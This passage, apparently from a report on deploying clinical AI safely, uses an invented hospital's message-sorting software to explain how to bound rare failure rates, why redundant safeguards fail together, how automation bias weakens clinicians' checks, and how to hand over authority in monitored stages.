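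Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. The message sorter is slow in this sense, because it gets an urgent message about every three hours but could label one in seconds. The hospital is therefore limited by the number of urgent messages that clinicians have found and labelled, rather than by computer time.

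The error rate of the labels also has to be lower than the miss rate being claimed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later review of the problem, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the testers judge each result correctly. If the hospital's clinicians wrongly label 1 urgent message in 100 as routine, no number of messages they label can show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000.

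The 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini also has a simple result about the future. If someone starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it work for a time t without failing, the chance that it works for another t is one half. More generally:

chance of m more successes after n successes ≈ n / (n + m)

After 3,000 urgent messages without a miss, the chance of getting through the next year's 2,920 without one is about 51%. This is consistent with the rule of three, which follows from the same calculation. A miss rate below 1 in 1,000 can still mean one or two missed patients a year.

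### Adding what is already known

People usually know something about a failure rate before they test it. Bayesian methods let them state their beliefs about the rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then update it with the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new dye for X-ray scans. The standard dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. The new dye has caused none in 167 patients, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the standard dye's rate.

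Suppose a doctor expects the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that it is no more than five times as risky. Winkler and colleagues show that this belief is about equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 patients who had no reaction gives 0.042 reactions in 195 patients, an expected risk of 0.022%. The doctor can then be 95% sure that the risk is no more than 0.11%.

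The gain comes from assuming that the new dye resembles the old one. With other priors that had the same average but were held with greater or lesser confidence, the bound rose as high as 0.4%. Priors meant to express ignorance gave bounds from almost zero to 1.8%. When there have been no failures, the data are too weak to correct a bad prior, so the hospital should have to defend its choice of prior.

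The new sorter's supplier might report 3,000 urgent messages without a miss at another hospital. If the invented hospital's clinicians count ten of those as one of their own, they can add 300 messages to the 300 they have tested, which halves the bound on the miss rate to 0.5%. The one-in-ten discount is a judgement, and the sepsis alarm's uneven results across hospitals are a good reason to keep it steep. The clinicians should write down the discount before they see their own results.

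A supplier's record with other products adds less. If all n earlier products succeeded and nothing else is known, a formula in the 1993 paper puts the next one's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, that is 90%.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers have examined a system and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, a failure-free test supports a prediction roughly ten times as long as it otherwise would. Nobody can examine a large neural network in that way, so a hospital that claimed 95% confidence that its sorter had no faults would be making the number up. The tenfold gain is available for the fixed list of phrases, because a programmer can check it line by line.

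A high estimate of a failure rate is not always the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was about 2% if the rule-of-three bound was used as the false-positive rate, but about 5% with a prior based on what experts knew about the test. Similarly, a hospital that overestimates the rate of false flags to be safe could lead its nurses to take urgent labels less seriously than they should.

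### Testing more of the rare and difficult messages

Suppose 1 urgent message in 200 comes from a patient with a torn aorta, and the new sorter misses all of these messages but no others. Its miss rate is 0.5%, so the claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 urgent messages is true, even though it sends about 15 patients a year with a deadly condition to the routine pile. A test on 300 ordinary urgent messages would contain 1.5 such cases on average, and would have a 22% chance of containing none.

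An enriched test set includes many more of these messages than the hospital normally receives. If clinicians collect 300 varied messages about torn aortas, perhaps from several hospitals, and the sorter flags every one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate for that condition alone. The hospital would need about 20 years to receive 300 such messages itself.

To estimate the miss rate in use from an enriched test, the hospital has to weight each group's miss rate by that group's share of real urgent messages. Suppose a sorter misses 10% of urgent messages that play down the symptoms and 0.1% of the rest. If half the test messages play down the symptoms, it misses about 5% of the test. If only a tenth of real urgent messages do, it will miss about 1.1% in use. The hospital can redo the calculation if the shares change. It should be careful when adding up several upper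 bounds, because *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining them compounds the pessimism.

Enriched sets also contain only the difficulties that somebody has thought of, so the hospital needs a random sample of live messages as well. That sample includes unforeseen difficulties in their true proportions, though it may contain very few of each.

### Two safeguards that fail on the same patients

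A hospital can also reach a low failure rate by combining safeguards that are each only fairly good. Suppose the invented hospital goes back to its original sorter, which misses 5% of urgent messages, and adds a second one from a different company with the same miss rate. A message goes to the routine pile only if both sorters mark it "routine". Multiplying the two rates gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or about 7 missed patients a year instead of 146.

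This is correct only if the second sorter does as well on the messages that the first one missed as it does on the others. In general:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Littlewood and Strigini explain why the second factor is usually larger than 5%, even when separate teams have written the two programs and never spoken to each other. Some inputs are harder than others, and a failure by one program is a sign that the input is a hard one. Suppose a tenth of urgent messages play down the symptoms:

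| Kind of urgent message | Share of urgent messages | Missed by each sorter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays down the symptoms | 10% | 41% | 16.8% |
| Plain | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 1.7% |

Within each row the sorters fail independently, so multiplying their miss rates is correct. Across all urgent messages, both sorters miss the same 1.7%, which is about 49 patients a year and nearly seven times the naive figure. Two language models trained on much the same text may do worse, because they may also share particular mistakes.

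John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 separately written versions of one program. According to Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million inputs, and the average version failed on 0.07% of them. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Critics disputed aspects of such experiments, but other researchers confirmed the result.

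A second safeguard is still worth having. In the table, it prevents two-thirds of the misses but produces more false flags. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability to some extent. But it is a mistake to claim the gain predicted by multiplying the safeguards' failure rates together without measuring it.

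The invented hospital can run both sorters on the 400 urgent messages in its test set and count how many both miss. It should expect 1 if they fail independently and about 7 if the table is right. Very reliable systems fail together too rarely for such a count to work. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with joint failures once in 100,000 hours. A year's testing would probably show no joint failures, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate more than 300-fold.

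### What counting can't replace, and when it is enough

An engineer who has read an infusion pump's program can know that it rejects every rate above the limit, including rates nobody has tried. Counting test results, by contrast, supports conclusions only about cases like those tested, and for an opaque system it can be hard to tell which cases are alike. A bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 20-tonne one, because load affects steel in a smooth and well-understood way. Software normally has no such measure of stress, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, so a sorter that recognises a subtle stroke may still miss an obvious one.

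If the hospital knew the mechanism, it would also know whether two sorters rely on the same clue, and whether an update has changed the part of the model that the earlier tests checked. If the update hadn't changed that part, the hospital could continue the count. Some faults, like the pneumonia networks' predictions of low risk for asthmatics, never appear in the count, however many past patients the test includes.

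Counting cases is enough to support some claims, though. The invented hospital accepts at most one case of serious harm a year, and one in ten missed patients comes to such harm. A sorter with no other safeguard could therefore miss at most 10 of the year's 2,920 urgent messages, or 1 in 292. By the rule of three, about 880 urgent messages without a miss would support the claim that the sorter meets this limit. Those messages would take 110 days to arrive, and during that time the sorter's version must stay the same and staff must read every message it marks as routine. The patients who write in those months must also be typical of the year.

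In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit depends on what evidence people can collect, so no single number applies to every system. A single hospital would reach its limit quite soon. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 urgent messages, which would take the hospital about a century to collect.

A hospital that needs such a low rate can change the arrangement so that less depends on the software. Under British nuclear guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini described it in 1993, plant designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Designers who needed a lower rate had to add separate protection. At the invented hospital, if nurses caught 93% of the misses on the same day, the sorter could miss 5% of urgent messages instead of 0.3%, and the hospital could check that it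 stays within that limit by testing a few hundred messages.

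## Whether staff will catch the system's errors

The hypothetical hospital can accept a sorter that misses 5% of urgent messages only if its nurses catch 93% of the misses. Hospitals and suppliers usually give a vaguer assurance that a clinician remains in charge, which establishes who is responsible for a mistake but not how often anyone will notice one. Researchers have tried to measure how often clinicians notice mistakes by giving them wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

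### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with a suggested rating beside each. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such studies, reports that the most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

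The AI in this experiment was simulated, though the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new product. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The study also compares right advice with wrong advice, so the gap may partly reflect how much right advice helped. The study is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even experts, but a clinic can't use it to estimate how much accuracy it would lose.

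*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called them unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it.

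Experience also helped the radiology residents in a simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. When the AI's estimate of cancer risk was wrong, junior residents chose the correct next step 45% of the time instead of 77%, while senior residents did so 89% of the time instead of 91%. But each group had only ten residents, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, which may have made them easy for senior residents to reject. Wrong AI output affected Dratsch's most experienced radiologists more.

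Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

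That average covers all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three faulty ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the errors could not mislead the rest. Since all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

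Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, tested 223 physicians and nurses. Each judged from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin around a wound, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the recommendation was correct, and accuracy fell when it was wrong. Overall, adding the AI made no clear difference. (Tenfold odds would raise a 50% chance of being right to 91%. They do not make a right answer ten times as likely, as a later review has it.)

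People who said they trusted AI did not do significantly worse in this study, so a hospital can't protect itself by choosing sceptics to check the system. Skill at the task mattered more. Participants who had judged wounds well on their own, or had relevant qualifications, made more correct decisions. An earlier study of the task, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, found that people with certified training in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong advice.

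Some evidence also comes from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. They therefore caught about three-quarters of the errors, which is respectable but well short of 93%.

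Clinicians also turn down good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that these physicians scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. So telling staff to be more suspicious is not enough, because they would also reject more right answers.

### Two trials with better news

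*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The trial had 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Specialists looked at each report for about 15 seconds, and consultations took 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4.

Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on patients who had not, and it did little better than chance. If the specialists had been copying the chatbot's assessments, the two sets of notes should have looked different. This result is welcome because it comes from busy clinics with real patients. But the researchers planted no errors, and a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may write a note that looks like any other.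 The doctors' notes disagreed with the chatbot's reports in only 3% to 6% of cases, which could mean that the chatbot was nearly always right or that the doctors deferred to it.

The trial also made copying awkward. The report appeared on the patient's phone, so a doctor who wanted to use its wording had to type it out. A hospital whose software fills in the doctor's form doesn't have this protection, so it shouldn't expect the same result.

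Swedish breast screening provides stronger evidence that people and AI can work together safely. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or, as usual, by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, some of which readers had missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

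Staff can make better decisions overall with the system even if wrong advice makes some individual decisions worse, provided the advice is seldom wrong and easy to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image in seconds, but a nurse who is told that a message is routine isn't pointed to anything specific to check.

### The nurse and the "routine" pile

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. Errors of omission are the main danger at the invented hospital, because staff see no flag on the urgent messages that the software misses.

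Sánchez describes a small experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in the National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the set, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Suppose a nurse rereads the invented hospital's routine pile, and would catch 80% of the software's misses if the messages had no labels. If the "routine" label cost her the same proportion as the missing prompt cost those readers (39 ÷ 71 ≈ 0.55), she would catch only about 45%. As before, one in ten patients who get past both checks comes to serious harm:

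| Share of the software's misses that the nurse catches | Urgent messages that get through in a year | Patients seriously harmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146 | 15 |
| 45% | 80 | 8 |
| 80% | 29 | 3 |
| 93% | 10 | 1 |

Even if staff catch 80% of the system's errors, that is not enough for a hospital that tolerates one case of serious harm a year. If they catch 45%, patients could be worse off than before the hospital bought the software, because nurses who recognise 98% of urgent messages on their own would miss only 58 a year.

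Urgent messages are also hard to find in the pile. It receives 353 messages a day, of which 0.4 are urgent, or about 1 in 880. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for a target object in cluttered pictures similar to luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1 in 100 did.

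### Why people stop checking

A nurse who agreed with every "routine" label without reading the message would be right 99.9% of the time. Each correct label gives her another reason to trust the next one, and days can pass between wrong labels. Dratsch and colleagues established their imaginary product's credibility with only ten correct suggestions.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A second nurse who can see the first nurse's verdict may therefore add less protection than it seems.

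Time pressure makes staff more likely to miss errors, according to reviews that van Zyl cites. At a minute each, 353 messages take almost six hours. A nurse with two hours has about 20 seconds per message, which is enough to notice "crushing chest pain" but perhaps not a worrying combination of a new tablet and an old diagnosis.

Checking can also take far more work than agreeing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. To find out whether "a bit of indigestion" is harmless, the nurse may have to open the record and telephone the patient, which could take ten minutes, while accepting the label takes one click.

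**Alarm fatigue.** Staff who hear too many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in one month in five intensive-care units with a total of 77 beds. They examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. Doctors override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, according to a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, although many of those overrides are justified.

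At the hypothetical hospital, five in six "urgent" flags are false, and the same staff may also have to answer sepsis alerts and other alarms. If the nurses came to dismiss 5% of the truly urgent messages that the software flagged, they would miss about 139 patients a year, almost doubling the number missed by the software alone.

**Loss of skill.** People who stop doing a task may get worse at it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648).

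Sánchez stresses that this was not a randomised trial. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season may have mattered, and nobody knows whether any loss of skill lasts. The result still deserves attention because the hospital's fallback depends on the same skill. When the server stops, nurses must sort the messages themselves, perhaps after a year of mostly reading ones the software had already sorted. Liu and colleagues add that new staff may never acquire the skill. They would then resemble the junior residents, who were the easiest to mislead.

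### Whether explanations help

An explanation might alert the nurse to a bad label, but the evidence for this is weak. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure, sometimes with advice from a deliberately biased AI. The biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps should have revealed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

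Other results are more favourable. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which physicians were more accurate when the advice came with a mark on the X-ray showing the area the prediction was based on. The mark probably helps because the doctor can see where to look and judge what is there. A fluent paragraph supporting a diagnosis is harder to check. Sánchez suggests that checking an AI's diagnosis may take much the same reasoning as making one.

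In the invented hospital, highlighting the words behind the software's label could help staff catch errors of commission more than errors of omission. If the software highlighted the words that led it to mark a message "urgent", a nurse could dismiss a false alarm faster. But it can't highlight a symptom it failed to detect, and a highlighted "repeat prescription" beside a "routine" label might even draw her attention away from the sentence about numbness in one arm.

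### Remedies, and how good the evidence is

The evidence for remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Staff could make their own judgement before they see the software's, as a teaching method described by Liu and colleagues requires of trainees. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the method makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate.

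The nurse in the invented hospital needs to judge messages independently, because her job is to catch what the software missed. Hiding the labels in the routine pile would achieve little if she knows which pile she is reading. Instead, one nurse could deal with the urgent queue at once while another reads all 400 messages in order of arrival, without labels. The software would compare the second nurse's verdicts with its own, and a clinician would look at any message that she marked urgent and the software labelled routine. She would read 47 more messages than before, which would take about 47 minutes. One message in 50 would be urgent instead of one in 880, which should also help her stay alert.

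Planting test errors is a long-standing practice outside medicine. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and reveal the test to the screener immediately afterwards. In later laboratory work, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. This has not been proven to work for patient messages, but planted errors are also the most direct way to measure what share of errors the nurse catches.

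If the hospital planted four urgent messages a day in the routine pile, it would have 100 after 25 days. A nurse who catches 93% would miss about 7 of them, and one who catches 80% would miss about 20. It would be best to base the planted messages on the 20 or so that the software missed in its own test, with the details changed. The hospital has to keep planting messages after it has measured how many the nurses catch, because a nurse who sees four planted emergencies a day will be more alert than one who sees a real one every two or three days. The software must also withdraw each planted message before anyone tries to phone the fictitious patient.

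Some direct evidence supports showing staff how uncertain the system is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

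This is a preprint, and it tested the two cues together, so nobody can tell which one helped. The traffic light is a second opinion from other models. They may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted, but they could share a language model's natural mistakes, just as two sorters can miss the same patients. A hospital should test such a signal on its own software's real errors. The software's confidence rating would be a poor substitute, as the psychiatric triage test showed.

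Limits on workload are based more on common sense than on trials. Laboratories that check cervical smears for cancer offer a precedent, because their staff also spend the day looking for rare abnormalities. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked screeners were missing cancers, American rules set a maximum of 100 slides per person in 24 hours and required laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the slides that screeners had passed as normal. A hospital could set similar limits for messages, and plant errors to find out when in a shift staff begin to catch fewer of them.

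### When a human check does not count as a safeguard

Chemical plants apply a stricter test before counting a person as a safeguard. In layers of protection analysis, engineers credit a safeguard only if it is designed for the particular hazard, is independent of whatever has already failed, works dependably and leaves auditable records. They usually assume that even a trained operator with a clear alarm and enough time to respond will fail about one time in ten.

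By that standard, many clinicians who are nominally in charge would earn no credit. A nurse who reads only flagged messages can't catch an emergency that the software failed to flag. One who sees the software's label first is not judging independently, so her catch rate has to be measured with the label showing. If she has 20 seconds for a message that takes a minute, or needs a manager's permission to overrule the software, the check is mostly a formality. The same is true of a check whose catch rate nobody has measured. A low number of overrides can't substitute for that measurement, because staff will rarely overrule software if it is always right or if they have stopped checking it.

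The invented hospital's 93% is already more than the chemical engineers would normally allow. If staff caught 90% of the errors in its planted tests, the software could miss at most 100 urgent messages a year, or 3.4% of them instead of 5%. If staff caught only 45%, the software could miss at most 18, and the hospital would need much better software or a different safeguard.

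## Handing over in stages, with limits and a way back

A hospital can't measure how many of the software's errors its nurses catch until they are working with it, and by then a missed error may already have harmed someone. The invented hospital can reduce this risk by giving the sorter a little authority at a time and deciding beforehand what would justify taking it back.

### Five stages, and the test for entering each

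| Stage | What the software changes | What the hospital needs to see first |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Nothing, because staff don't see its labels | Good results on past messages |
| Advice | Nurses see the labels but read messages in order of arrival | At most 14 misses among 240 urgent messages in the silent run |
| Sorting with full review | Nurses read flagged messages first and all the others the same day | Nurses catch at least 93% of planted misses with the labels showing |
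| Sorting with partial review | Nobody reads some of the routine messages that day | Months of full review in which almost no urgent messages turned up in the part that nurses would stop reading |
| Action without review | The software books appointments or replies to patients by itself | The software's own errors stay below the ceiling on harm, and staff can undo its actions |

The riskiest step is from full to partial review. The software misses 146 urgent messages a year, and under full review the nurses catch all but 10 of them. If the nurses read a random half of the routine queue and did equally well on that half, 78 would get through, and about 8 patients would be seriously harmed instead of one. Software that misses 5% of urgent messages should therefore stay under full review unless it can identify a group of messages that is much safer than the rest.

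The hospital can also limit each stage to one clinic on weekday mornings, when experienced nurses are present. A new version of the software should go back to the silent run.

### A silent run in Toronto

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe testing a model at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original collection. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on new patients without telling the doctors its predictions, and its AUROC was 0.50.

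The model labelled every kidney as blocked, so its sensitivity was 100%. A team that checked only for missed cases would have thought it perfect.

The main cause of the low AUROC was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They had first suspected differences between the patients. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and the affected side differed too, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

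The researchers had found this repair by experimenting with data from the patients in the silent run, so they retrained the model and ran it silently on another group, where the AUROC was about 0.91. The model still wrongly flagged nearly half of the unblocked kidneys, which doctors would need to know before using it.

Hospitals have little guidance on how to do this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found in the patients. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the Toronto study, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

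A silent run can also supply evidence for the safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an English service that ran its system silently, then used the results to choose settings and prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends adding stress tests at this stage, such as tests on scans distorted by metal implants, and documenting them before the system influences care.

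### Thirty days at the invented hospital

In 30 days the hospital receives 12,000 messages, of which 240 are urgent. The nurses read them all in order of arrival, as they do now, while the software labels them without showing the nurses its labels. Clinicians then review a random sample of the messages that both called routine, and the roughly 1,200 on which they disagreed, most of which are routine messages the software flagged as urgent.

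Suppose the software missed 12 of the 240. Its sensitivity in the run would be 228/240, or 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. At the hospital's volume, that interval corresponds to between about 88 and 263 missed patients a year. The result is consistent with the supplier's claim of 95% but can't prove it.

The same calculation sets the limit at 14 misses, the most that keep the whole interval above 90%. Software that really catches 90% of urgent messages would pass only about 2% of the time, but software that really catches 95% would still fail about one time in four by chance. The supplier may therefore reasonably ask for a longer run, agreed in advance.

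The silent run is also meant to expose any difference between the archive and live use, such as the one in Toronto. If the software caught 95% of urgent messages in the archive but only 85% in the live run, the hospital should look for the cause before it calculates anything else. The website might be cutting off long messages, for example, or sending them before the patient's list of diagnoses has loaded. The hospital should also count the messages that got no label and the flags that arrive after the last nurse has gone home.

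### Deciding in advance when to stop

Once the software is live, people have reasons to keep it going, and they can explain away any single miss. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies and reports on clinical AI after development. They found that monitoring led to action more readily when the hospital had already linked it to corrective steps. The invented hospital might adopt these rules:

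- **Pause at once** if messages go unlabelled for ten minutes, if the software does anything outside its task description, or if a patient comes to serious harm after a wrong label. The pause lasts until clinicians know whether the same fault could affect others.
- **Go back a stage** if the software misses 20 urgent messages in 30 days.
- **End the project** if urgent patients are not reaching a clinician sooner after six months.

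The limit of 20 missed urgent messages a month is a compromise. Software that still catches 95% of urgent messages misses 12 a month on average, but by chance it would miss 20 or more in about 2% of months, so the hospital would step back unnecessarily about one year in five. If the software caught only 90%, it would reach the limit in about 83% of months. A lower limit would detect that drop more often but would also make the hospital step back unnecessarily more often.

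This works only if staff find nearly all the misses. If they found half, software that had fallen to 90% would produce about 12 known misses a month, the same number the hospital expects from healthy software with complete checking.

Any nurse in charge of a shift should be able to pause the software without a manager's permission. Restarting it should require the agreement of someone who didn't choose the software. Restarting should be harder because doing it by mistake could kill someone, whereas an unnecessary pause slows sorting for a few hours.

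### Why accurate software may not help patients

An accurate alert does nothing for a patient whose nurse was already on the way, or for one whose nurse is too busy to respond. It can do harm by drawing the nurse away from someone sicker. *AI as an intervention* therefore argues that medical AI should be judged like a treatment, by what happens to patients, ideally in a randomised trial. A silent run can't provide that evidence because nobody acts on the outputs.

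*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of sepsis alarms measured outcomes. In the best known, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five American hospitals. It monitored about 590,000 patients, and 6,877 of them had sepsis that TREWS flagged before staff started antibiotics. Among these 6,877, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

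That is encouraging, but all these patients had TREWS. The study compared prompt responses with late ones, and patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly may have had other advantages. In a hypothetical hospital, confirming an alert has no effect on whether a patient dies. Half the alerts come on quiet shifts, when clinicians confirm 70% of them promptly and 12% of patients die. The other half come on busy shifts, when clinicians confirm 30% promptly and 20% of patients die. Mortality is still 14.4% after prompt confirmation and 17.6% after late confirmation, a difference of 3.2 percentage points.

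Patients with obvious sepsis may likewise get both quick confirmation and the right treatment, while those with a confusing illness may get neither. Statistical adjustment can only account for differences that researchers measured. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism and reports later concerns that the analysis left out false detections and patients who had antibiotics before the alert. The 3.3-point difference is an association, so a hospital that buys TREWS shouldn't promise its board that mortality will fall by that amount.

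A trial in Thailand avoided this problem by randomly assigning groups of patients to an alarm or to usual care. With the alarm, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. This is good evidence that the alarm sped up treatment at one hospital, though faster antibiotics don't necessarily reduce deaths.

The invented hospital could run its own small trial by choosing at random each morning whether nurses read messages in the software's order or in order of arrival. A few weeks would be enough to show whether urgent patients reached a clinician sooner with the software's order. Serious harm is too rare to compare this way, so the hospital would have to rely on the link between delay and harm to estimate the effect on harm.

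### The Swedish trial of sorted mammograms

The strongest outcome evidence for letting AI sort patients comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. In the AI group, the software scored every examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (Lång and colleagues, 2023 safety report). Examinations that scored 10 were read by two radiologists, as is usual, and the rest by one. If a tenth of examinations score 10, each needs an average of 1.1 readings instead of 2, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% that the trial measured.

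Halving the number of readers could have led to more missed cancers. The final results therefore focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The AI group had 82 and the other group had 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

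Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more. The upper end of the interval, 1.18, is just below that limit, so the AI group passed. But the interval also includes 1, and a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count but goes further than the trial can support.

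Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced later, and some may have been harmless. Reassuringly, the gain was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest kind, which are more often harmless. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

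This is still much better evidence than most hospital AI has. It supports using AI to decide which cases are worth a second reader's time, but not leaving cases unread, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. For the invented hospital, it supports full review in a different order, and only weakly supports partial review.

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that getting started is easy because it only requires connecting the software to existing computer systems. The Toronto model failed at that step, so a screening clinic that copies the Swedish method still needs its own silent run.

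### Letting the software pass a case to a person

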